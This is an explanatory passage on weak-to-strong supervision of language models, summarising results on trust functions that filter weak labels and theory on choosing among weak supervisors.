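A student that can't average out its supervisor's mistakes may still be able to avoid them. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict whether each weak label is correct. The network takes as input the supervisor's internal activations at the last token of its answer, rather than the confidence the supervisor expresses. They train it on one dataset with known answers, then use it to score labels on another dataset of the same type or on other examples from the same dataset. The student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

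The table gives some of the results for the largest students. The world knowledge score is an average over five multiple-choice benchmarks. Every training method in a row used the same number of examples. The fourth column shows results for weak labels the researchers sampled without regard to trust.

| Task | Supervisor | Student before training | Unfiltered weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
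|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| World knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

These tasks have more than two possible answers, so a supervisor that is right 7% of the time can still be much better than chance. On the chess puzzles, 95% of the labels the trust function chose from that supervisor were correct, and on world knowledge, 98% were. For mathematics, only 69% of the labels chosen from the 1.7B supervisor were correct, and filtering helped little.

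The Qwen3 chess student did better with trusted weak labels than with correct ones. The trust function tends to select easier puzzles, but training on equally easy puzzles chosen without regard to trust gave 35.9%, less than the 38.1% from unfiltered puzzles. Keeping the trusted puzzles but replacing every weak label with the official answer gave 43.6%, almost as much as the weak labels. So most of the advantage came from which puzzles the student saw, though their being easier doesn't explain it.

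The methods used equal numbers of examples, so the experiments show that a trusted label is more useful than one chosen at random. They don't show whether a student should discard the less trusted labels, since no student trained on the whole weakly labelled pool. In a separate test, Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose a trust threshold that kept 16.1% of the labels, with fewer than 10% of those wrong. If the labels were binary, the kept ones would have an edge of at least 0.8, and sρ′² would be at least 0.10. As a rough estimate from the filtering condition, filtering at that level would then help whenever the whole pool was less than about 66% accurate.

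Choosing the threshold also requires correct labels. The researchers use Hoeffding's inequality to put an upper limit on the noise rate among the kept labels. If 5% of the kept labels in a test sample were wrong, the sample would need about 600 kept labels to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 10%. When only 16.1% of labels pass the threshold, collecting that many takes about 3,700 examples with known answers. Trying many thresholds on the same sample weakens the guarantee.

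A trained student can also become the next supervisor. The researchers repeated the procedure on chess with successively larger Qwen3 models, ending with the 14B model, which scored 48.2%. It scored 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest supervisor and 40.0% when it learned from correct labels. However, trust functions work less well when the type of task changes, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess, so somebody still has to supply correct answers to similar questions.

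### Choosing a supervisor for a particular student

The best choice among several weak supervisors depends on which questions the student already answers correctly, as well as on each supervisor's accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student with 60% accuracy could learn from a supervisor with 70% and end up at 75%. If the student is right only where the supervisor is right, at least one of them is right on 70% of questions. If their errors are independent, that figure rises to 88%, which leaves room for improvement. The paper compares 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks to test whether similarity between supervisor and student predicts the student's gain. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, cite it as evidence that gains depend on how well the two models complement each other, as well as on accuracy.

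Li and Cai work out the consequences for linear students that minimise squared error. In the simplest case, the student learns the closest approximation to its labels that it can represent. Any supervisor error that it can represent passes through in full, and the rest drops out. The student's average squared error is therefore

A + (the part of the supervisor's squared error that the student can represent),

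where A is the error the student would have even with perfect labels. The student does better than its supervisor if the part that drops out is larger than A.

In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This could happen if a supervisor's error had two parts, of size 4 and 1, and A were 2. The student's error would be 2 + 1 = 3 if it could represent only the smaller part, and 2 + 4 = 6 if it could represent only the larger. Weighting supervisors by their accuracy can therefore lead a student to ignore the one it would learn most from. In a simulation with structured errors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the errors pointed equally in all directions.

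Comparing the supervisors' answers with each other doesn't solve this. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the correct answers differ, but each supervisor and trained student gives the same answers in both. A student of the first supervisor does worse than that supervisor in one situation and better in the other. Without any correct labels, no method can distinguish the two, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

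A fairly small number of correct labels can settle the choice. When Li and Cai's learner picks weights for combining k supervisors, the error it adds by choosing imperfectly is roughly

σ²(k − 1)/n

at most, where n is the number of correct labels and σ² the variance of their own noise. With five supervisors and σ² = 1, about 400 correct labels would keep the added error near 0.01, however complex the student is. In simulations, deciding whether students would improve on their supervisors took about 100 correct labels when all the comparisons depended on the same missing information. When the comparisons were independent, the number rose from 175 for 2 comparisons to 749 for 256. These experiments used only synthetic data, and the theory doesn't cover full fine-tuning of a neural network, so nobody yet knows how many correct labels the same decision would take for language models.
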